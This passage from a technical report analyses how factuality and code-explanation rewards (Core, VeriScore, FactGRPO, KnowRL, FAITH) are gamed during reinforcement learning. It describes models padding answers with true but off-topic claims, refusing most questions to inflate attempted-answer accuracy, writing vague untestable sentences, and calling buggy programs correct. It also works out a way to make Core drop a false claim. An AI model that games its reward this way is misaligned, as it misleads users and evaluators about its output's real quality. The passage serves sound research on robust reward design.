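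These results don't establish how the filter would hold up in training. Jiang and colleagues trained their models on filler that suited the unfiltered scores, so no model could adapt to Core. They acknowledge that Core may not stop every kind of manipulation. Their check on ordinary text is also weak. One annotator rated 40 texts for triviality and repetition, and the texts from which Core had removed many claims scored only slightly higher than the others (1.70 against 1.50 for triviality, and 2.85 against 2.80 for repetition).

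They describe the added computation as minimal but give no running times. The number of entailment comparisons grows with the square of the number of claims, so 20 claims need 380 comparisons and 40 need 1,560. The models are small, though, and the first version ran them on a single graphics card. The filter also leaves fewer claims to verify. When Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024) applied it to biographies from 12 language models in *DNDSCORE*, the average number of claims fell from 43 to 24. In a claim-to-test checker, every discarded claim would save a call to the translator and a test run, so Core might save as much computation as it uses.

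### What is obvious about a function

Core uses one list of obvious statements for a whole domain. That suits biographies, since everyone is a person and breathes, but what is obvious varies much more between functions. "Returns a list" is obvious for top_k, which also takes a list. The same claim is informative for Python's built-in function sorted, which returns a list even when given a tuple, because a reader might expect a tuple back. If H contains "{name} returns a list", Core discards the claim for both functions. If it doesn't, the claim may count for both, and the nearly empty explanation B of top_k can regain its perfect score.

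Core allows other weighting functions, so a designer could give a claim less weight the more probable it is given the function's name and parameters. "Returns a list" would then get a low weight for top_k and a higher one for sorted. A designer could also weight a claim by how many mutants (copies of the program with one small change) fail the claim's test.

A code explainer also has an almost unlimited supply of filler that looks informative. For example, "top_k([7, 2, 9], 2) returns [9, 7]" is true, specific and improbable given only that top_k is a function. The explainer could write dozens of different examples like this, all easy to get right. Core would count every one because none entails another, although a reader learns little after the second.

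Examples can even remove a false claim from the count. Suppose an explanation claims that the result always has exactly k elements, which is false when the list is shorter than k. It also gives four true examples, such as that a list of three scores with k = 2 yields two elements. The general claim entails each example, so Core can't select it together with any of them. If the general claim has a probability of 0.2, its weight is 1.61 before subtracting ε. If each example has a probability of 0.6, their combined weight is 2.04, so Core keeps the examples and drops the false claim. The sum treats the examples as independent evidence, though all four make nearly the same point. If the entailment model fails to detect the entailment, all five claims count and the examples act as padding. Nobody appears to have tried this attack, but it follows from the formula.

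Core's formula has the opposite effect when a text lists incompatible alternatives. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, a decomposer splits the statement that a coin "lands head and tail" into the combined claim and its two halves. Core selects the combined claim over the halves because it is so improbable, and the score is 0 instead of 50%. An explanation that hedged by asserting two incompatible return values would lose credit in the same way.

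The entailment model could also misclassify claims about code. "The returned list is in descending order" and "the input list is in descending order" share most of their words, but only the second reveals the side effect. A model that classified them as paraphrases would make Core drop one of them, possibly the one a programmer needs. Jiang and colleagues found that switching between three entailment models hardly changed their scores (correlations of 0.98 or higher), but they compared the models on ordinary biographies.

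### How the split changes the score

Core can only choose among the claims the decomposer gives it, and decomposers produce padding of their own. One decomposer turned an ordinary description of North Sentinel Island into 80 claims, including "The Sentinelese are a people" and "Visitors are not allowed". Filtering changed the text's factual precision by more than 80%.

Wanner and colleagues measured how much the score of a fixed text depends on such choices. A split claim like "He was a director" doesn't identify the person, so some checkers rewrite each claim so that it makes sense by itself. The researchers varied whether this rewriting happened before or after the split, and whether the verifier was given the added context. The average score for the same biographies ranged from 33.0% with splitting alone to 61.5% when they added context first, then split the text and gave the verifier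 the context. Adding context first also creates repetition, because a phrase like "an American filmmaker" is added to several sentences and becomes a separate claim each time.

Core reduced the differences between methods in the number of claims but not in the scores. The methods produced 36 to 45 claims per biography, of which 20 to 24 remained after filtering, but the filtered scores still ranged from 32.3% to 59.2%. Core also missed some repetition, and in one biography it kept several differently worded claims that all meant "Dr. Dre was a rapper".

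Finer splitting doesn't reliably make a checker more accurate either. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) compared verifiers' balanced accuracy on whole texts and on split ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on supported and unsupported texts, so guessing scores 50%. On claims from Wikipedia, FActScore's splitting method raised a weak verifier from 54.8% to 56.9% but lowered a stronger one from 80.0% to 71.1%. On longer ChatGPT answers, GPT-4o-mini scored 65.3% without splitting, 67.3% with VeriScore's method, which produced five claims per answer, and 57.9% with FActScore's, which produced nine. Hu and colleagues attribute these results to a trade-off, since smaller claims are easier to judge but each split can introduce errors. FActScore's method tended to split too finely, while VeriScore's tended to leave out context. FActScore's 57.9% rose to 67.0%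 when a language model pointed out the errors and the decomposer revised its claims.

Lost context could be especially harmful in code explanations, because many claims hold only under a condition. For example, the claim "For a negative k, the function drops the |k| smallest elements" is true of top_k. If the decomposer omits "For a negative k", the translator may test the claim with k = 1 on a list of three scores. The function then drops two elements instead of one, so the test fails and the explainer loses reward for a correct and useful sentence.

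Even if a developer keeps the same decomposer throughout training, the explainer can change its sentences to suit that decomposer. Under S/T, a false sentence lowers the score less if it yields one claim than if it yields five, and a true sentence raises the score more if it breaks into many pieces. An explainer could therefore raise its score by wording safe statements so that they break into many claims and doubtful ones so that they break into few. Core would limit the gain when one piece entails another, as "returns the highest scores" entails "returns scores", but not when the pieces are logically separate.

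## Padding learned in training: Meta's factuality reward

The models that Jiang and colleagues trained had filler to imitate. Chen and colleagues, nearly all at Meta, instead trained a model to answer general-knowledge questions and rewarded it for the share of its claims that a web search supported. When the reward ignored relevance, the model padded its answers with true statements that had little to do with the question. They published the experiment in August 2025, and it later appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026.

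The experiment's figures are measurements, but the calculations for top_k below and the conclusions about code explainers are inferences.

### How VeriScore counts claims

The reward gets its counts from VeriScore, which Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) designed because earlier scorers treated every statement as checkable, including opinions and trivia such as "3.2 is a number". VeriScore processes a text sentence by sentence, with up to three sentences before and one after as context so that it can replace pronouns with names. It extracts claims that describe a single event or state and skips advice, fiction and opinion. It then searches Google for each claim, using the claim itself as the query, and a language model compares the claim with up to ten results.

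Three annotators compared VeriScore's claim lists with SAFE's and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgments. Checking the claims was harder. When annotators compared 320 claims with the search results, they found 55% supported, 3% contradicted, and 42% impossible to settle either way. VeriScore counts unsettled claims as unsupported, so a true but poorly documented fact lowers a model's score as much as a false one. General statements that many web pages repeat are much more likely to count as supported, which probably makes general knowledge useful as filler.

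VeriScore doesn't check whether a claim answers the question. Song and colleagues left SAFE's relevance check out of VeriScore because it also removed claims worth verifying. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore, with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

### Three terms in one reward

Chen and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. They had a larger model write 7,000 questions and used 3,000 for a first round of supervised training. They sampled ten answers to each of these and trained Llama to imitate the one with the highest precision. They used the other 4,000 for reinforcement learning, with four answers per question and a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. VeriScore normally takes about two minutes per answer, which is too slow for reinforcement learning. A parallel version that used 32 graphics cards for claim extraction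 and verification took under five seconds.

With S for the supported claims (the paper writes F) and T for all extracted claims, the reward is

R = S/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + S) + μ · W

The first term is precision with 1 added to the denominator, which avoids dividing by zero when an answer contains no claims. The second term rewards detail on a logarithmic scale, so going from 10 to 20 supported claims earns about as much as going from 20 to 40. In the third term, W is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. λ and μ are the weights on detail and the judge's verdict. An answer in the wrong format gets −1 whatever it contains.

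The judge is the original Llama model. It first writes its own answer to the question, then decides which of the two answers being compared is better. Its instructions tell it not to check facts and not to let length influence the verdict. W therefore measures general quality, and relevance is only one part of that.

### What the model learned from each term

The table gives averages over six benchmarks of questions that call for long answers. The win rate is how often GPT-4o, a stronger model not used in the training, preferred a model's answer over the original model's. The original model's win rate is 50% by definition.

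| Terms in the reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and judge | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
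| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Training on precision alone raised precision by almost 25 points and added supported claims, but GPT-4o preferred the original model's answers more than half the time. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign of reward hacking, because some of the facts in the answers were less relevant to the question. The ablation doesn't show the loss of detail that their introduction reports, and they don't say which runs produced the short answers. Smoothing may explain the difference, since an answer with one true claim scores 1.00 under S/T but 0.50 under S/(T + 1).

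The model trained on precision and detail has the highest precision in the table and the lowest win rate. Specific facts are easy to get wrong, so its high precision would be surprising if it had learned to give more real detail. On closer inspection, the researchers found that correct but general and less pertinent statements had inflated its precision and detail scores.

The claim counts fit this explanation. The model trained on precision and detail made 8.3 more supported claims per answer than the model trained on precision alone, and only 0.4 more unsupported ones. About 95% of the net addition was therefore supported, compared with about 75% of all claims in the precision-only answers. When the reward also included the judge, adding the same detail term brought 3.8 more supported claims and 2.0 more unsupported ones, or 66% supported, which looks much more like ordinary detail. These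 comparisons are rough because each model comes from a separate training run, and the paper gives no results from repeated runs. The detail term was also so small (λ = 0.01) that going from 30.0 to 38.3 supported claims added only about 0.002 to the reward, while the rise in precision added almost 0.05. Some of the difference between the precision-only run and the run with detail added could therefore be chance.

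In the early experiments, the model was asked who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law instead. A code explainer could pad its explanation of top_k in the same way. It could say that the function sorts a list, then add that Python's sort keeps equal elements in their original order, that slicing a list makes a new list, and that negative indices count from the end. These facts are all true and easy to test. They are also neither obvious nor repeated, so the Core filter would probably count most of them unless its optional relevance weight removed them.

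The model trained on precision and the judge, which Chen and colleagues present as their main result, may also pad some answers in ways the averages don't show. On Factory-Hard, a set of especially difficult questions, its precision rose from 22.2% to 54.8% and its supported claims from 7.8 to 20.2, the largest relative gains on any of the six benchmarks. Factory-Hard was also the only benchmark where the model's win rate stayed below 50%, at 47.1%. The model had no search engine, and training on 4,000 other questions is unlikely to have taught it the answers to these. It may have learned to leave out guesses and include more facts from its earlier training, or to make safer but less relevant claims, as in the Wildes answer. Nobody counted the irrelevant claims, so it is unclear which happened.

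The paper's sample answer shows both kinds of change. When asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the original model invented a founder and a figure for annual emergency visits. The trained model left these out and added the correct address. But it gave the address twice and wrote that the hospital "offers a broad spectrum of medical specialties" and "provides a range of services".

Rewarding more claims doesn't always make answers worse. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Li, Wang and colleagues at Baidu trained a 14-billion-parameter model with GRPO. With FActScore as the only factuality reward, the model's win rate on the LongFact benchmark was 29.6%. When they also rewarded the number of claims, the win rate rose to 70.3%. Precision fell slightly, from 78.0% to 75.7%, as one would expect if the new claims were real details. The model's answers were fairly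 short to begin with, at roughly 26 supported claims, so there was probably more useful detail to add. A bonus for more claims therefore seems to produce either detail or filler, depending on which the model can supply more easily.

### Why smoothing rewards padding

Adding 1 to the denominator changes which explanations score highest. If P is the precision S/T, the smoothed term equals P · T/(T + 1). Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that this term increases with the number of claims even if precision stays the same. When every claim is true, the term is T/(T + 1), which is 0.50 for one claim, 0.80 for four and 0.95 for twenty. Adding true filler to an explanation with no errors therefore still raises the score a little, which it wouldn't do under S/T.

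The next table applies this to the four explanations of top_k. A has five informative claims and one error, B has almost no content, C is A with 14 trivial true claims added, and D includes a harmful false claim that passes its test. The last column adds the detail term with λ = 0.1.

| Explanation | S | T | S/T | S/(T + 1) | With detail term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 6 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
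| A without its error | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.01 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| C | 19 | 20 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.20 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.96 |

With smoothing, B falls from a tie for first place to last, and the corrected A beats both B and D instead of tying with them. An explainer trained on this reward could no longer do well by writing only "returns a list". But C, the padded explanation, moves to first place, ahead of even the corrected A, although C still contains the error. The detail term widens C's lead.

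Smoothing also encourages slightly riskier claims. A new claim now raises the expected reward if its chance of passing exceeds S/(T + 1), rather than S/T. For an explanation with three true claims and no errors, this threshold drops from 1.00 to 0.75, so adding a remark about negative k that the explainer gets right four times in five would raise the expected reward. A filler claim that is certain to pass would raise it more, though, and requires no knowledge of the function.

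This effect is larger in shorter texts. Doubling an explanation from five true claims to ten raises the smoothed score by 0.08. Meta's answers contained about 40 claims, and doubling their length at 70% precision would have raised the score by less than 0.01. Adding just ten claims certain to be true would have raised it by 0.06, mostly by diluting the errors. Dilution was therefore probably the main cause of the padding there, and smoothing a minor one. Smoothing would matter much more in code explanations, which often make only a handful of claims.

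### The relevance judge as a remedy

Adding the judge to the precision reward clearly helped in this experiment. The win rate rose from 43.5% to 54.4%, while precision fell by only 1.6 points and supported claims by one per answer. Chen and colleagues also tried a simpler safeguard, which did less well. They trained a model offline on pairs of answers that differed in length by no more than 10%, where the better answer had higher precision. This should have kept the model from simply shortening its answers, and precision did reach 67.8%, with slightly more supported claims than the original model. But its win rate was 37.8%, so keeping the length constant evidently doesn't keep the content useful.

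However, the judge had limited influence on the reward. With μ = 0.1, winning the comparison adds as much to the reward as 10 points of smoothed precision. Padding that raises precision by more than 10 points therefore increases the reward even if the judge rejects the answer every time. At λ = 0.1, detail could outweigh the judge too. Going from 29 to 44 supported claims adds about 0.04 to the reward, as much as winning 41 more comparisons per hundred. This may be why the hacking returned at that setting and the win rate fell to 45.7%.

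The benchmark averages suggest that the reward would have preferred padded answers even at λ = 0. Leaving smoothing aside, the model trained on precision and detail would have scored 0.745 + 0.1 × 0.369, or about 0.78. The model trained with the judge would have scored about 0.74 under the reward it was trained on. This estimate uses GPT-4o's verdicts in place of the training judge's, but the training judge would have had to favor the second model's answers by 64 percentage points to close the gap. The judge therefore seems to have steered training away from padding without removing the incentive to pad, so longer training might have brought the padding back.

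The comparison with the original model's answer also leaves room for padding, because W is 1 whether the new answer is slightly or much better. A model that wins comfortably can add filler without lowering W, as long as its answer still wins. When all four answers in a group win, W is the same for each, so the judge has no effect on the advantages.

Training can also exploit the judge, since it is a model too. The judge might favor confident wording or neat headings, and a policy that learned to produce them would earn the bonus without becoming more relevant. Chen and colleagues have some evidence against this, because GPT-4o, which was not used in the reward, also preferred the final model's answers. To guard against the same kind of problem with VeriScore, they ran it with different models in training and evaluation. That protects against the quirks of a particular model but not against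 a flaw in the scoring rule, and both versions of VeriScore give credit for true statements that are off topic. The researchers acknowledge that optimizing against VeriScore could bias the model toward VeriScore's quirks. They also did no human validation, which they considered too expensive at an estimated $4 per answer.

Other results make the remedy look less dependable. Amatya and colleagues found no measurable benefit from the relevance term when they reran the training with about a tenth of the steps. Li and colleagues included a penalty for long answers and a model of human preferences, weighted at 0.1, in their reward. When the only factuality term was the average truthfulness of the claims, the win rate on LongFact was still just 36.8%. The two rewards have different scales, so the weights aren't directly comparable, but adding a quality score to a precision reward isn't always enough.

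A judge for code explanations would need to see the function as well as the explanation, and its instructions would matter a great deal. A judge that ignores correctness, as Meta's did, might well prefer D, which is short, clear and wrong about the caller's list. It might mark down C for its padding, but with μ = 0.1, C would still score 0.90 to A's 0.81 even if the judge approved A and rejected C. Only the corrected A, at 0.93, would score higher than C.

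Li and colleagues got better results with a checklist. For each question, they sampled eight answers from the original model, kept the claims that Wikipedia supported, and removed duplicates and unimportant items, which left about 11 facts. They then rewarded the model for the share of these facts its answer covered, as well as for accuracy. The win rate on LongFact rose to 94.6%. Adding true but off-topic claims doesn't increase the checklist reward, because the model can't add items to the list, but it can still raise the average truthfulness of the claims, which remained part of the reward.

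For code, a developer could build a similar checklist by sampling many explanations of a function from the original model and keeping the claims that pass their tests. But the checklist would contain only claims that the original model already produces. If none of the sampled explanations of top_k included the fact that the call reorders the caller's list, the checklist would give the explainer no incentive to include it.

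## Answers that leave little to check: five factuality rewards reproduced

Padding raises a score by adding claims that are sure to pass. A model can also raise its score by making almost no claims, but only if the scoring rule favorably scores answers with nothing to check. Amatya and colleagues reproduced five methods for training models to be more factual, and for two of them, how good the trained model looks depends largely on how such answers are scored.

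The results below were measured on general-knowledge questions, except in one study where models judged whether Python functions were correct and worked on a logic task. The reward thresholds follow from the formulas, but their implications for code explanations are inferences.

### One model, five rewards

| Method | How the model learns | What the method rewards |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | From pairs of answers ranked in advance | Precision, S/T |
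| FactAlign | From answers and sentences labeled good or bad | Precision combined with the number of supported claims |
| KnowRL | GRPO | Correct short answers, refusals, and supported facts in the reasoning |
| FactGRPO (Meta's reward) | A variant of GRPO | S/(T + 1), detail and a relevance judge |
| FAITH | PPO, another reinforcement-learning algorithm | Answers suited to what the model seems to know |

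Amatya and colleagues first rebuilt each of the five methods in its original setup, and none reproduced in full. For example, FLAME's gain in factual precision held up, but the claim that it achieves this without reducing helpfulness didn't. They then used each method to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and scored long answers with VeriScore.

The table gives averages over 490 biographies. F1 combines precision with recall, and recall here is the number of supported claims divided by 20, capped at 1. In the last two columns, a claim earns credit only if it is relevant to the request.

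| Model | Claims | Supported | Precision | Precision, relevant only | F1, relevant only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 12.0 | 0.351 | 0.283 | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 0.338 | 0.294 | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 0.343 | 0.284 | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 0.281 | 0.237 | 0.291 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 0.342 | 0.301 | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.374 | 0.372 | 0.036 |

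On this benchmark and three others, only two results were significantly better than the untrained model's, both in the last two columns. FactGRPO's F1 is 0.017 higher, but the gain is no longer significant if recall uses 23 claims instead of 20. FAITH's precision is 0.089 higher because its answers contain almost no information. Each method had only one training run, often with a smaller budget than the original, so these results don't show that the methods can't work.

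### One-word answers

FAITH's biographies average three words. They have the highest precision in the table and by far the lowest F1.

The scoring rule matters most on Alpaca-Fact, a set of requests for factual information, where FAITH averaged only 0.1 claims per answer. FAITH's precision is 0.101 if answers without claims count as zero and 0.781 if they are left out of the average. The untrained model scores 0.618 and the other four methods score between 0.58 and 0.63, so FAITH is far behind all of them under the first rule and far ahead under the second. The ratio of its two scores implies that only about 13% of its answers contained any claim.

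The reward doesn't seem to have caused this brevity. FAITH begins with supervised training on short reference answers, which cut the average biography from 274 words to 3, and reinforcement learning left it at 3. FAITH therefore shows how a metric can score nearly empty answers, but not that a model learns to write them because they are rewarded.

### Refusals that leave the score

*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to showing a learned exploit. It trains models that reason at length before answering short factual questions. A correct answer earns +2, a wrong answer −1, and an explicit refusal such as "I don't know" +1. Smaller terms reward the right format and supported facts in the reasoning. One of the paper's headline scores is the share of attempted questions that the model answers correctly, so refusals don't count.

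Amatya and colleagues tested the released model on 500 questions from SimpleQA, a benchmark of hard factual questions. The base model had refused 10.2% of them and got 9 of the other 449 right, for a score of 2.0% on the questions it attempted. The trained model refused 93.0% and got 2 of the other 35 right, so its score nearly tripled to 5.7% even though it gave seven fewer correct answers.

The published results show a milder version of this. In a test on 300 SimpleQA questions, training reduced a DeepSeek model's wrong answers from 234 to 173 and increased its refusals from 61 to 122. The number of correct answers stayed at 5, so its score rose from 2.1% to 2.8% only because it attempted fewer questions. Ren and colleagues see this as the model learning the limits of its knowledge. That interpretation is fair, because a refusal is better for the reader than an answer that is wrong 98%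 of the time. But the score alone doesn't show whether the model has instead stopped answering questions it could get right.

The same reward can produce very different models. In four of the retraining runs by Amatya and colleagues, the refusal rate reached 97 to 100% by the last fifth of training. In a fifth run, which used the published learning rate after a first stage of supervised training, it stayed near 0.2%. That run started with almost no refusals, so its sample groups rarely contained one for the update to reinforce. A run with the same first stage and ten times the learning rate also started below 1% but ended at 98%.

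### How much a refusal should earn

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p. A correct answer earns R, a wrong one W, and a refusal Q. Answering has the higher expected reward if

pR + (1 − p)W > Q, which means p > (Q − W)/(R − W)

For KnowRL, the threshold is (1 + 1)/(2 + 1), or 2/3. Amatya and colleagues derive the same figure, and it is consistent with their SimpleQA results, since a model that is right 2% of the time should refuse nearly everything under this reward. They report that the code adds the supported-facts term only to wrong answers, which lowers the threshold slightly. If half the facts in the reasoning are supported, a wrong answer scores −0.5 instead of −1, and the threshold becomes 0.6.

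Other rewards set the threshold differently. *TruthRL* (2025) gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for a refusal. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show in *TIAR* that under this scheme, refusing scores better on average when the chance of being right is below 0.5. For short questions, *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives only 0.1 for a refusal. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives an expression of uncertainty the same reward as a correct answer.

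| Reward | Right | Wrong | Refusal | Answering pays if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | +2 | −1 | +1 | 0.67 |
| Ren and colleagues, refusals penalized | +2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| *TruthRL* | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Wang and colleagues, short questions | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* | 1 | 0 | 1 | never |

Two of these rewards changed behavior roughly as the thresholds predict. When Ren and colleagues changed the refusal reward from +1 to −1, the refusal rate on SimpleQA fell from 41% to 20%, the untrained model's rate, and wrong answers rose from 58% to 79%. During training, refusals first rose, then fell as the model learned to guess.

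Under the 0.1 reward, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model nearly stopped answering SimpleQA, where less than 4% of its attempted answers had been correct. Its wrong answers fell from 71% to 13% of all SimpleQA questions. On the easier TriviaQA, it still attempted about three quarters of the questions, and its correct answers rose from 34% to 45%.

The argument does not fully predict the result in the last row. If a refusal earns as much as a correct answer, refusing everything is optimal, yet the model in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* abstained mainly on questions it would have got wrong. On one benchmark, its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22% to 40%. One reason is that GRPO compares each answer only with others sampled for the same question, so a question whose sampled answers are all correct does not train the model to refuse.

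Hard questions create the opposite problem. *KARL* (2026) finds that groups containing only wrong answers and refusals dominate what a model learns about refusing. In these groups, rewarding a refusal even slightly more than a wrong answer favors refusing. Once the model refuses every time, it stops learning from the question, even if it could have learned the answer.

### Long answers shrink too

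The writer of an explanation chooses how many claims to make, not just whether to answer. Under S/T, the expected score is the average of the claims' chances of passing, so an explainer does best by making only its safest claim. This is better than making no claims if an answer without claims scores 0, but if such an answer scores 1, no other answer can score higher.

Wang and colleagues observed this kind of shrinkage in reinforcement learning on long answers. Their main reward is 1 if every claim in the answer has support and 0 otherwise, so including even one doubtful claim risks losing the whole reward. The instructions also tell the judge to treat opinions and disclaimers as harmless because they need no evidence, so an answer that contains nothing else can pass.

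The reward includes a penalty of at most 0.2 for uninformative answers, so an empty answer that passes can still earn 0.8. A detailed answer that avoids the penalty earns more on average only if the chance that all its claims pass is above 80%. For ten independent claims that are each 97% likely to pass, that chance is 74%.

After training, the Qwen model's biographies contained 5.2 claims, down from 16.6, and the share of correct claims rose from 29% to 52%. The share of fully correct answers rose from 5% to 44%, but the evaluation counts a refusal as fully correct. Human evaluators found that the trained models refused to answer about 30% of these questions, so refusals may account for about two thirds of the 44%.

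Wang and colleagues call the evasive answers reward hacking and tried two further remedies. They rewarded answers that a judge found more informative than the original model's, but this didn't restore the missing claims. They suspect the judge still preferred the shorter answers because the long originals contained so many errors. Rewarding the number of claims relative to the original answer made the answers longer but gave the lowest accuracy of the variants they compared. Replacing the all-or-nothing reward with S/T made little difference.

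### Filler in place of a refusal

The reward of Chen and colleagues, which Amatya and colleagues call FactGRPO, gives no credit for precision or detail to an answer that makes no claims. This removes most of the incentive to avoid making claims, but a model that knows nothing about the subject can still earn reward by writing about something else. In one reproduction run, the model was asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. It replied that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named some famous ones. This answer scored 0.93 out of 1 for precision, although it made no claims about Suarez.

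For every method except FAITH, between 178 and 223 of the 490 biographies contained at least one true but irrelevant claim. FAITH had only one such biography. FactGRPO's average reward also rose with the number of these filler claims in an answer. Answers with more filler may differ in other ways too, but the formula also rewards filler, since adding a supported claim always raises S/(T + 1).

Amatya and colleagues present this as reward hacking, but their results don't show that training made filler more common. Filler appears in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, the bottom of the range. Removing credit for irrelevant claims lowers FactGRPO's precision on biographies by 4.1 points, compared with 6.8 for the untrained model. On Alpaca-Fact, FactGRPO has the larger drop, 15.3 points compared with 12.7. The run had only 400 training steps, about 11% of the published number, and its average reward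 hardly changed. The reward clearly gives credit for filler, but this run was probably too short to show whether a model learns to produce more of it.

The automatic relevance labels probably overstate the amount of filler. Two of the researchers independently labeled 300 claims without seeing the automatic labels. Where the two agreed, they confirmed the automatic label for 99% of the claims kept as relevant but only 55% of those removed.

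The same audit found that most of VeriScore's mistakes are wrongly rejected claims. Its verdicts matched the annotators' shared judgment on 84% of the claims. The annotators agreed with 97% of its acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. The sample was balanced between accepted and rejected claims, so these rates may not hold for answers in general. The annotators disagreed with each other on 22% of the claims. The source of evidence mattered even more. When the researchers checked the biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points for every method that writes long answers.

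Wrong rejections favor refusing over stating a claim, because the reward depends on whether a claim passes, not on whether it is true. Suppose a refusal earns 2/3 of the reward for a passing claim, a false claim earns nothing, and the checker rejects one true claim in five. A claim must then be more than 83% likely to be true, instead of 67%, for stating it to have a higher expected reward than refusing. In a claim-to-test checker, tests with broken setups would have this effect.

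### What a vague sentence about code should earn

A code explainer rarely needs to refuse, since it is given the function's code. It can get the same effect as a refusal by writing a sentence the translator can't test. Suppose the explainer is unsure what top_k does when k = 0. It can claim that the function raises a ValueError, which the translator can test. It can also avoid a test by writing that the function "handles k = 0 appropriately" or by leaving the case out.

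U is the number of untranslatable statements, which T excludes. Dropping them gives S/T, counting them as failed gives S/(T + U), and assigning each a fixed score v gives (S + vU)/(T + U). The table compares these rules with v = 0.3, using the five true claims of explanation A as a base.

| Explanation of top_k | Drop | Count as failed | Fixed score of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five true claims and the false one about k = 0 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
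| Five true claims and "handles k = 0 appropriately" | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Five true claims only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "Makes an appropriate selection" and "returns a list" | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| "Makes an appropriate selection" only | undefined | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| "Returns a list" only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the checker drops statements it can't translate into tests, the explainer can replace any doubtful claim with a vague one without penalty. The designer must also choose a reward for explanations with no testable claims. Excluding them from their GRPO group would neither encourage nor discourage them. If they received a perfect score, no other explanation could score higher.

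Counting vague statements as failed removes their advantage but encourages guessing. A vague statement gets the same reward as a false one, so the model does better with a specific claim that has even a 10% chance of passing. A reader would be worse off with a confident statement that is wrong nine times in ten than with "handles k = 0 appropriately". The rule also penalizes true statements that no test can check, such as descriptions of the function's purpose.

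If a vague claim earns a fixed score v, a specific claim is the better choice when its chance of passing exceeds v, so v has the same role as the refusal reward in KnowRL. At v = 0.3, the reward favors stating a claim with a 50% chance of passing but favors vagueness when the chance is 20%. An explainer can also earn 0.3 on any function without describing its behavior, which gives it an incentive to be vague if most of its specific claims would fail.

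All three rules still give full marks to an explanation that leaves out the difficult case or says only "returns a list". They affect the choice between a vague sentence and a specific one but don't remove the incentive under S/T to make a few safe claims. The document-testing score, n_pass − w · n_fail, differs because it counts each claim separately. Adding a claim raises the expected score if its probability of passing, p, is above w/(1 + w), however well the other claims do. At w = 10, near the values that worked best for detecting errors, this threshold is 0.91, so adding a claim that the explainer gets right nine times in ten would slightly lower the expected score.

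Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) ran the closest measured test of a fixed score for an uncheckable statement about code in *Honesty Is a Race*. They showed small models Python functions, half of which had a bug introduced by a single change. A model could answer BUGGY and give an input meant to make the function fail, which earned r if the input exposed a bug, or answer CORRECT, which earned b without any check. The simplest prediction is that the model learns to call buggy programs correct if b is larger than p · r, where p is how often its bug reports succeed.

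The two code models started with p at 0.74 and 0.71. The table gives b as a fraction of r so it corresponds to v.

| b as a fraction of r | Result for both models |
|---|---|
| 0.75–0.77 | They called nearly all buggy programs correct |
| 0.35–0.37 | They kept reporting bugs and still recognized correct programs about as often as before |
| About 0.24 | They reported most bugs but called about half of the correct programs buggy |

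The results at the two ends suggest that v can be too low as well as too high. When the unchecked verdict earned very little reward, models that learned to report bugs in faulty programs also began reporting them in correct ones. A code explainer might also start to invent specific errors and side effects for functions that have none. Each of these code results comes from one run per model, and at a fraction of about 0.6 the models were still recovering from a near-total collapse when training ended. CORRECT is also a verdict that is either true or false, whereas a vague sentence may have too little content to be either.

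The right value can also change during training. On a logic task in the same study, models rewarded only for valid certificates got better at producing them, and their success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.87. Some runs that started slightly below the threshold therefore recovered. With a control reward given at random, with the same starting average, every run below the threshold collapsed.

For code explanations, the success rate probably also depends on the kind of claim. If claims about return values pass 90% of the time and claims about side effects only 25%, a fixed score of v = 0.3 would encourage specific statements about return values and vague ones about side effects. Claims about side effects might pass less often because they are harder to get right or because their tests break more often. A designer would have to measure the pass rate for each kind of claim and set v below the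 lowest rate among the kinds that matter to readers.

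## Specifications that say nothing: reinforcement learning in Dafny

The claim "handles k = 0 appropriately" can't be tested because it has no exact meaning. Every condition in a formal language has one, so a model can't avoid the check by being vague. It can still write conditions so weak that any program satisfies them, and researchers have measured this in models that write specifications for Dafny programs. Their results are about formal conditions, so applying them to prose explanations is an inference.

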